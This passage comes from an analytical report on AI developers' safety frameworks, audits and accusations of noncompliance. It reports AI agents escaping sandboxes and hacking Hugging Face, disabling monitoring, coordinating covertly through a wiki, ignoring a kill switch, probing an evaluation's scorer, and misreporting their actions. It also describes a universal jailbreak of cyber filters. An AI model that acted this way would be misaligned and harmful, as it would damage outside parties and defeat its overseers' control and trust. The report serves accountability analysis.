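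| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause development and deployment | It promises delay only in two situations that depend on competitors. Elsewhere it "would strongly consider" a pause |
| Help with known types of biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 protections, in place since May 2025 | At least the same protections, whatever competitors do |
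| Theft of a model by a state | A stricter security standard at a later safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such commitment. The threshold is now higher, and Anthropic recommends that developers who reach it make a "strong argument" for safety |
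| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | A published Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models that only staff use |

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which every developer would gain if all held back but any that did so alone would lose. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one paused to build safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

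In announcing the change, Anthropic credited the old policy with forcing it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But it said the capability thresholds had proved much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

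Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined the levels it had left blank to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

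GovAI also argues that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Not admitting it would have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. It would also have undermined any procedural check, because the reviewer starts from the company's own finding about which threshold applies.

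Critics read the change as a broken promise. Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. But every earlier version let Anthropic loosen its commitments in some circumstances. The 2023 text allowed a substantial loosening in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly. A footnote in the 2024 text allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. GovAI therefore treats all the old commitments as conditional in principle, although it notes that others think the pause commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were lax, whereas it now starts with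 weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

In GovAI's analysis, the researchers say they disliked the new version at first and became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was too high and justified the release anyway, it would draw less scrutiny. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. However, they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an open statement of that to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, since no other frontier developer explains its decisions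 to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress towards them.

The dispute is over what would happen if Anthropic paused alone. Anthropic's argument is strong if competitors would carry on. GovAI suggests that a pause could instead be a credible signal of danger and push governments and other companies to act. No developer appears to have made such a pause under its framework, so there is no evidence from a real case.

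Compliance reviewers lost less from the change than one would think from the public argument. Anthropic had never clearly defined the standards for its higher safety levels, so reviewers could not have tested them. The ASL-3 protections, which they can test, remain in place. The more serious loss is the rule against releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, which a reviewer could have applied knowing only that the safeguards were not ready.

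### When a competitor releases first

Under OpenAI's version of the competitor clause, which dates from April 2025, the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism when the framework appeared.

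OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It must rigorously confirm that the other release has happened, conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. A reviewer could easily check for the public acknowledgement, and could check whether OpenAI's safeguards are more protective if both companies disclosed enough. The judgement about overall risk is as open to interpretation as "sufficiently minimize".

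Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have already released. A lax competitor could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement. On that reading, OpenAI would not have to acknowledge this publicly. It may intend the clause's conditions to cover this case too, but it does not say so.

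Because each company considers the other's safeguards, one could justify weakening its own by pointing to a drop in the other's. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the weaker developer slows this decline but doesn't stop it, since a company can stay slightly above a falling standard. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

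### What graders have found

Stelling and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI scored each company on each criterion. They backed each of the 780 scores with a quotation from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They also broke the results down by the four parts of a framework, which shows where companies fall furthest short of their peers' best practices.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices | Difference |
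|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (thresholds and tests) | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Some companies weakened commitments between versions of their frameworks without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks may work better for a company's own learning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

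The paper acknowledges that its scoring involves subjective judgement and measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Its benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their rules, so a low score may reflect a young field as much as evasive drafting. Even so, low scores show that a reviewer who checks a company against its framework will often find few commitments to check.

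### The case for loose rules

Developers have a good defence of some of this slack, because rules written early often turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the effort for drawing out a model's abilities at 1% of computing power and called for a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. It also required ASL-3 automatically for a model with certain abilities to act autonomously. By October 2024 Anthropic had decided that specific testing methods go out of date, that evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be, and that those abilities did not call for ASL-3. A company bound to the 2023 text would have spent money on the wrong precautions, and its reviewer would have certified that it had followed its procedures.

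*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* first criticised the 2024 security standard as too vague. After discussion with readers, its author came to prefer commitments about the process for choosing safeguards, reasoning that nobody yet knew which safeguards would matter most and that committing to particular ones would waste resources. The author added that a strong version of this approach would need outside auditing.

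Developers can also argue that publicly amending their procedures harms them. Anthropic lost the trust of some observers over version 3.0, an example of the amendment cost *A* in the earlier cost model. But that loss depends on people noticing the change. Anthropic announced version 3.0 and explained it publicly at length, whereas Zhu found that developers often fail to identify clearly what they have changed.

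The defence works best for technical safeguards and poorly for procedure, because a company can say who must sign, how many days testers get or how long a proposed amendment must stay public before it takes effect without predicting what future models will be able to do. The grading results fit this distinction. Risk governance had the highest score for best existing practice, 75%, yet the median company scored only 20%. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any release above a certain capability level. Both would cost relatively little, and a reviewer could check either from the company's records.

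### Where a checker could still fail a developer

A developer that tests its models, files the reports and collects the signatures can release most of what it likes under these texts. But OpenAI and Anthropic have made some promises specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether they have been broken.

| Commitment | What a failure would look like | Would keeping it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
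| OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group | A model on sale with no report dated before its launch | Yes, until the tests finish |
| OpenAI requires multi-factor authentication and logged access for High models | Staff who can reach the model without it, or missing logs | Possibly, until the controls are in place |
| OpenAI halts development of a Critical model until it has specified a standard | Training records from the period between the Critical finding and the standard | Yes, until OpenAI writes the standard |
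| OpenAI publicly acknowledges any cut in safeguards that it makes because of a competitor | A lower requirement and no public statement | Only until the statement appears |
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | A gap of seven months | No |
| Anthropic's board and trust approve a Risk Report if comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision | A decision that rests on the comparison, with no record of both approvals | Yes, until both approve |
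| Anthropic's board approves any change to the policy, and the company publishes it by the day it takes effect | A new rule in use before the board's vote or before publication | Only until the vote and publication |
| Anthropic keeps filters on dangerous content at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" | Attackers get past the current filters more easily than the old ones | Yes, until the filters improve |

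Most of the delays in the last column end when the developer does something within its own control, such as finishing a test, holding a vote or writing a standard. None of these steps requires it to change its mind about releasing the model. A company in a hurry could do them all quickly, and if a reviewer found one missing, the company could probably complete it within days.

Anthropic's commitment on filters is different because executives cannot meet it just by signing off. Checking it requires attacking both the current filters and the original ones and comparing the results. If the current filters do worse, Anthropic has broken the commitment, whatever its executives decided. Anthropic's annual review covers only procedure, so this is the commitment it is least likely to test.

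## What has happened when AI developers were accused of breaking their procedures?

Outsiders have accused several developers of breaking their own safety commitments, and one developer has reported its own lapses. Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that compares what AI companies publish about each new model with the commitments in their safety frameworks.

### Anthropic's list of its own lapses

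In October 2024, Anthropic's staff reviewed the company's first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found four shortfalls, including the round of evaluations that finished three days late. Anthropic defended the delay, saying its teams had improved the tests by using the time to draw out more of the model's abilities. It did not report delaying any release because of the shortfalls.

For three of the four lapses, Anthropic's remedy included changing the wording of its policy. It lengthened the interval between evaluations, settled whether changing a test required a formal amendment, and noted that its techniques could not yet predict the safety buffer with confidence. For the fourth, the missing elicitation techniques, the only remedy was that staff began tracking such gaps. Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track its own compliance. A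 more flexible policy produces fewer breaches even if nobody behaves differently, while better tracking should reveal more of them, at least at first.

An outsider would have struggled to compile this list, because Anthropic had described the weak tests in an internal report. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting noncompliance, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

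### The watchdog's first claims

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the Midas Project's cases. She is the group's vice president, so this is the accuser's account, though it includes the companies' responses.

In the simplest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, before California's SB 53 took effect, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher responds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model carries out tasks on its own. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. Although a numerical limit is about as easy to check as a commitment can be, the dispute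 was still about which models it covered.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 led to the first dispute under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two kinds of safeguards for models rated High. Some protect against customers who misuse the model, and others protect against the model itself, in case it deceives staff, sabotages research or hides its abilities while OpenAI's engineers are using it. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against the model itself.

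The group's best evidence came from OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). In it, OpenAI explained that it had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time. It conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks." It added that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. A reader could think that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed these safeguards, but OpenAI said it had meant only models that could also work independently for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy.

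OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said its tests had shown no long-range autonomy in the model and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI may still have intended its reading when it wrote the rule, but it published that reading in the same document that announced the model. The Midas Project argued that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before the release.

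OpenAI's defence also depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust test for. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis and 50 million tokens (fragments of text). Government experts were working with the model, so this doesn't prove that it could have kept going alone. A reviewer with access to the Safety Advisory Group's papers could have asked how the group weighed that result.

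GovAI's point that Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold applies here too. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, on the old version's "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, and nothing published shows that OpenAI did. But OpenAI's finding on autonomy meant it did not need a set of safeguards that it admitted were not ready.

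The accusation came after the release and did not reverse it. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

A few days after the OpenAI release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch.

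The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, so that customers used an unannounced model for seven days. Google's deployment records would show which model was running on 12 February and when staff had evaluated it, but outsiders cannot see them. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

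### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment. They exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Within days, OpenAI was accused of breaking its promise to halt development of Critical models. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, several experts argue that the models appeared to meet this definition. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought they met it on a plain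 reading. But he acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not include the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that it was not required to have safeguards against misaligned models until one showed long-range autonomy. These models had reportedly operated on their own for days.

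OpenAI published its report on 26 August, alongside reports by two outside groups, METR and Redwood. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) summarises the main findings, which look very different from the measures OpenAI described in its Frontier Governance Framework in May.

| What OpenAI's framework describes | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Staff run models in sandboxes (sealed test environments), with outgoing connections restricted by default | About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack |
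| Multi-party approval, access controls and detailed logs protect unreleased models | Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials |
| Monitoring for unusual activity gives early warning | OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack |

A reviewer limited to documents would probably have passed OpenAI on all three rows, because the company had sandboxes, access rules and monitoring. METR learned more by studying what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together, which organisation charts and approval emails would not have shown. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, whereas early press accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers to a test.

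In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, state attorneys general quoted a report that OpenAI staff had found monitoring systems disconnected in earlier tests. Four people familiar with the company's training practices had also said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once. If those accounts are accurate, a few well-chosen interviews might have revealed the weakness in monitoring before July. The attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

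None of this settled whether the models were Critical, which under the framework is for OpenAI to decide.

### The missing risk levels

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce. The framework covers four categories of risk and sets three tiers for each except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it promised. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the same reporting, lists the releases as the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the group, OpenAI published no tier in any category for any of the three.

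OpenAI disputed this and said it complied with California's law. It said it invested heavily in assessing emerging risks and published the results in its system cards and frameworks. OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it had called "the foundation" of its approach when it published the newer document.

The text partly supports each side. OpenAI promises to "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting," but it doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model, and it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable." However, it also promises to review the tiers in every category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and it says it records the results in what California calls a transparency report, which developers must publish. A reader could reasonably expect to find the tiers there.

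The ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) can stand in for the missing tiers in some categories better than in others.

| Category | Rating for GPT-5.6 under the Preparedness Framework | How settled OpenAI considers the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High | Measurable thresholds that it uses for decisions |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High for biological and chemical risk | In place, with nuclear and radiological threats needing more research |
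| Harmful manipulation | No matching rating | No tiers defined yet |
| Loss of control | No matching rating, though below High for AI self-improvement | Exploratory, except for self-improvement |

A High rating probably corresponds to the second cyber tier, and Astra's Critical rating corresponds to the third. There is no rating for loss of control to match to a tier, although this was the risk that had just materialised. Besides the July attack, Capital.ro reports that researchers had found thousands of OpenAI's agents using an old German wiki to communicate. Over about six weeks, the agents posted some 18,000 messages, sharing answers and ways around their isolation. OpenAI's documentation for Astra did discuss people's ability to control the model, and described real-time monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

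The Midas Project argues that, without a published tier for Astra, nobody can tell whether its safeguards are the ones OpenAI's framework requires. But the framework doesn't attach particular safeguards to particular tiers, so publishing the tier would not allow that comparison either. Publishing it would still be useful to outsiders, though less than the group suggests, because it would commit OpenAI to a judgement that later events could contradict, for example that Astra could not reliably evade monitoring.

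OpenAI risked only a small fine. If each missing tier counted as a separate violation, there would be nine violations (three tiered categories in each of three releases) and a maximum penalty of $9 million. That is less than 0.002% of OpenAI's valuation, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. OpenAI does not appear to have delayed or withdrawn any of the models because of the allegation.

### Two states go to court

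California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Tom's Hardware noted in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* that the subpoena did not mean investigators had found a violation. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

His complaint concerns OpenAI's conduct towards the public more than its compliance with a framework. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, or a danger to the community at large, by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* adds that the state relies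 on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Neither article mentions SB 53.

Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky. Under SB 53 he could seek only a fine, which may be one reason to use older and broader laws. A nuisance claim also lets him avoid arguing about what "appropriate" means in OpenAI's framework, but he has to persuade a judge that the company's conduct endangered the public.

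OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. His answer mostly concerns what OpenAI did after July, while Bonta's central allegation is about what it did before. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

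Even in court, the state, like other outsiders, depends on the company's cooperation for information. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions".

Florida has asked for something closer to a compulsory outside check. Tom's Hardware reported in the autumn that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sought an injunction that would, among other conditions, temporarily bar OpenAI from frontier work unless a third party oversaw it. Such an order would make outside oversight a condition of development itself, which goes further than any of the American statutes. The Associated Press described California's suit a day after it was filed, and Florida's motion was still pending when Tom's Hardware reported on it. Neither report mentions a ruling.

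OpenAI has asked California to tighten SB 53. It proposed that the law require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another company's security and compromising its confidential information (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Under such a rule, a developer that disconnected its monitoring would break the law regardless of what its own framework required.

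### What did stop releases and training in 2026

Developers stopped work several times in 2026, usually after their own models had misbehaved. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until stronger security controls were ready, because it could not rule out that the model was Critical (Fortune, 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI had also suspended, for two weeks, one type of training that prepares models for release. OpenAI launched Astra in early September.

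Later that month an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that an agent also failed to respond when staff used a "kill switch". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

Anthropic also stopped some work. In July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

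The clearest case of a stopped release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization." Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal a fuller account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused.

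This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, though OpenAI had fairly little to lose by holding the model back. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so customers already had a strong model, and it hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision on CNBC as a normal one about a model that would not have been good for users. A model that misleads its users is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. That reason would have been weaker for a model that pleased customers but could help somebody build a weapon.

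No developer in these cases delayed a release because an outsider had found that it skipped a step in its procedure. A private review could have caused a delay without the public hearing of it. The outsider with the most visible influence was Hugging Face, which was itself the victim of the intrusion it found.

Outside findings about a model's safeguards have not always stopped a release. Before launching GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute a version with its cyber filters switched on. In about ten hours, the institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the filters on many different requests. It succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when given up to 200 attempts at each. In a separate exercise, expert testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the filters on earlier models and found six complete universal jailbreaks.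 OpenAI judged those six "not blocking" and said it would fix them. It released the model, reasoning that such methods would be hard to discover and that its monitoring could catch anyone who used one.

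## Does it matter who chooses, pays and informs the checker?

Most outsiders can examine an AI developer only if it invites them. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers got past the filters on GPT-5.3-Codex, is a government body, but the others are mainly private organisations that the developer selects, and the developer decides what they may see. Illinois will require an audit from 2028 but will still let the developer hire the auditor. The strongest evidence on whether this arrangement distorts what checkers report comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

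### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Industrial plants in Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to be replaced the next time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" found that the old system, in which industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors, was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while the true emissions were typically higher. Honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the limit, so the bunching suggests that auditors knew which number their client needed.

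The researchers changed three things for one group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central fund, so a plant could not punish an unwelcome report by withholding the fee. They also took second measurements, called back-checks, so an auditor who invented a figure risked being caught. Auditors then reported more truthfully and falsely passed a significantly smaller share of plants. The plants cut their pollution in response, although the legal limit had not changed.

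The experiment cannot show which change produced the results, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. Developers could keep choosing their own reviewers if back-checks on a sample of the reviews were enough. But if random assignment was essential, much of the outside review that AI companies now offer would have the same defect as the old system in Gujarat.

The auditors also measured a physical quantity, so an outsider with the right instruments could measure the same chimney and expose a false reading. Some findings in a compliance review can be checked in the same way. If a reviewer reports that Tarn's testers had their 14 days, a second reviewer can look at the access logs and find that they didn't. If Tarn instead promised "appropriate" testing and the first reviewer generously accepted an earlier round, the second reviewer could disagree with that judgment but not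 prove it wrong.

Gujarat's plants also faced a limit they had not written, whereas Tarn could respond to a truthful report by amending its own rule, which would cost it much less than the delay.

### What predicts a lenient audit

Brands that buy from factories abroad often send auditors to check whether suppliers follow a code of conduct. These audits resemble a check on a safety framework more closely, because the rules come from a private company and not from a regulator. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of them at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. In their summary of the paper, they report that audits yielded fewer violations when:

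- the audit team had been to that supplier before;
- the auditors had less experience or less training;
- everyone on the team was male;
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

An audit may list few violations because the factory is good or because the auditor is lenient. Short and her co-authors favour the second explanation. In *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a post about an earlier version of the study, they describe experienced, highly trained auditors and teams that include women as the most stringent. But the study was not an experiment. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a returning team may find fewer violations because the supplier fixed the ones it found last time. The result on payment still deserves attention because it agrees with the Gujarat finding, in an industry where auditors do far more than read instruments.

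Two of the four findings are hard to apply together in AI. The finding on training supports using the few specialists who understand frontier models, but the finding on repeat visits supports changing reviewers often. With so few specialists, a developer that changes reviewers every year will soon have to bring back a previous one or hire a novice.

### Small evaluators with large clients

*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, says the evaluators drew little attention until September 2026. It describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was money and asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

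The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how few resources outside checkers have. Two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit carried it out. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Capable and honest investigators could therefore still miss a good deal, whoever chose them.

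More money for third-party checks is on its way, but much of it comes from the companies being checked. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it useful knowledge of how customers use the models and a commercial interest in the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation."

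Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Such a rule is easier to apply to shares an evaluator already holds than to its hopes of being bought by the developer. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but another small company in its position might worry that a harsh report would affect a later offer.

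### The promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. As Krywko reports, he said that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Their tasks would include confirming that any slowdown in AI development was real. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would do the same, and promised "employee-like access".

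Amodei reserved a right to redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that reserving such a right in a first proposal meant "you've already lost the game in terms of safety." He also worried that auditors with a badge and a desk would go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise the people they drink with. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." The supply-chain finding on repeat visits gives their worry some support, since an evaluator with a desk in the building is an extreme case of a repeat visitor.

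The companies then negotiated the terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors on 22 September. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit. But if the principle applied to a skipped test, a company could run the test late, possibly after the release, and the report would describe a lapse the company had already corrected.

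In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings said the main difficulty is that a company's most valuable secrets can also be the evidence an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

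Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

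Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when the company announced the scheme, and the others have weaker rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilots.

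| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute |
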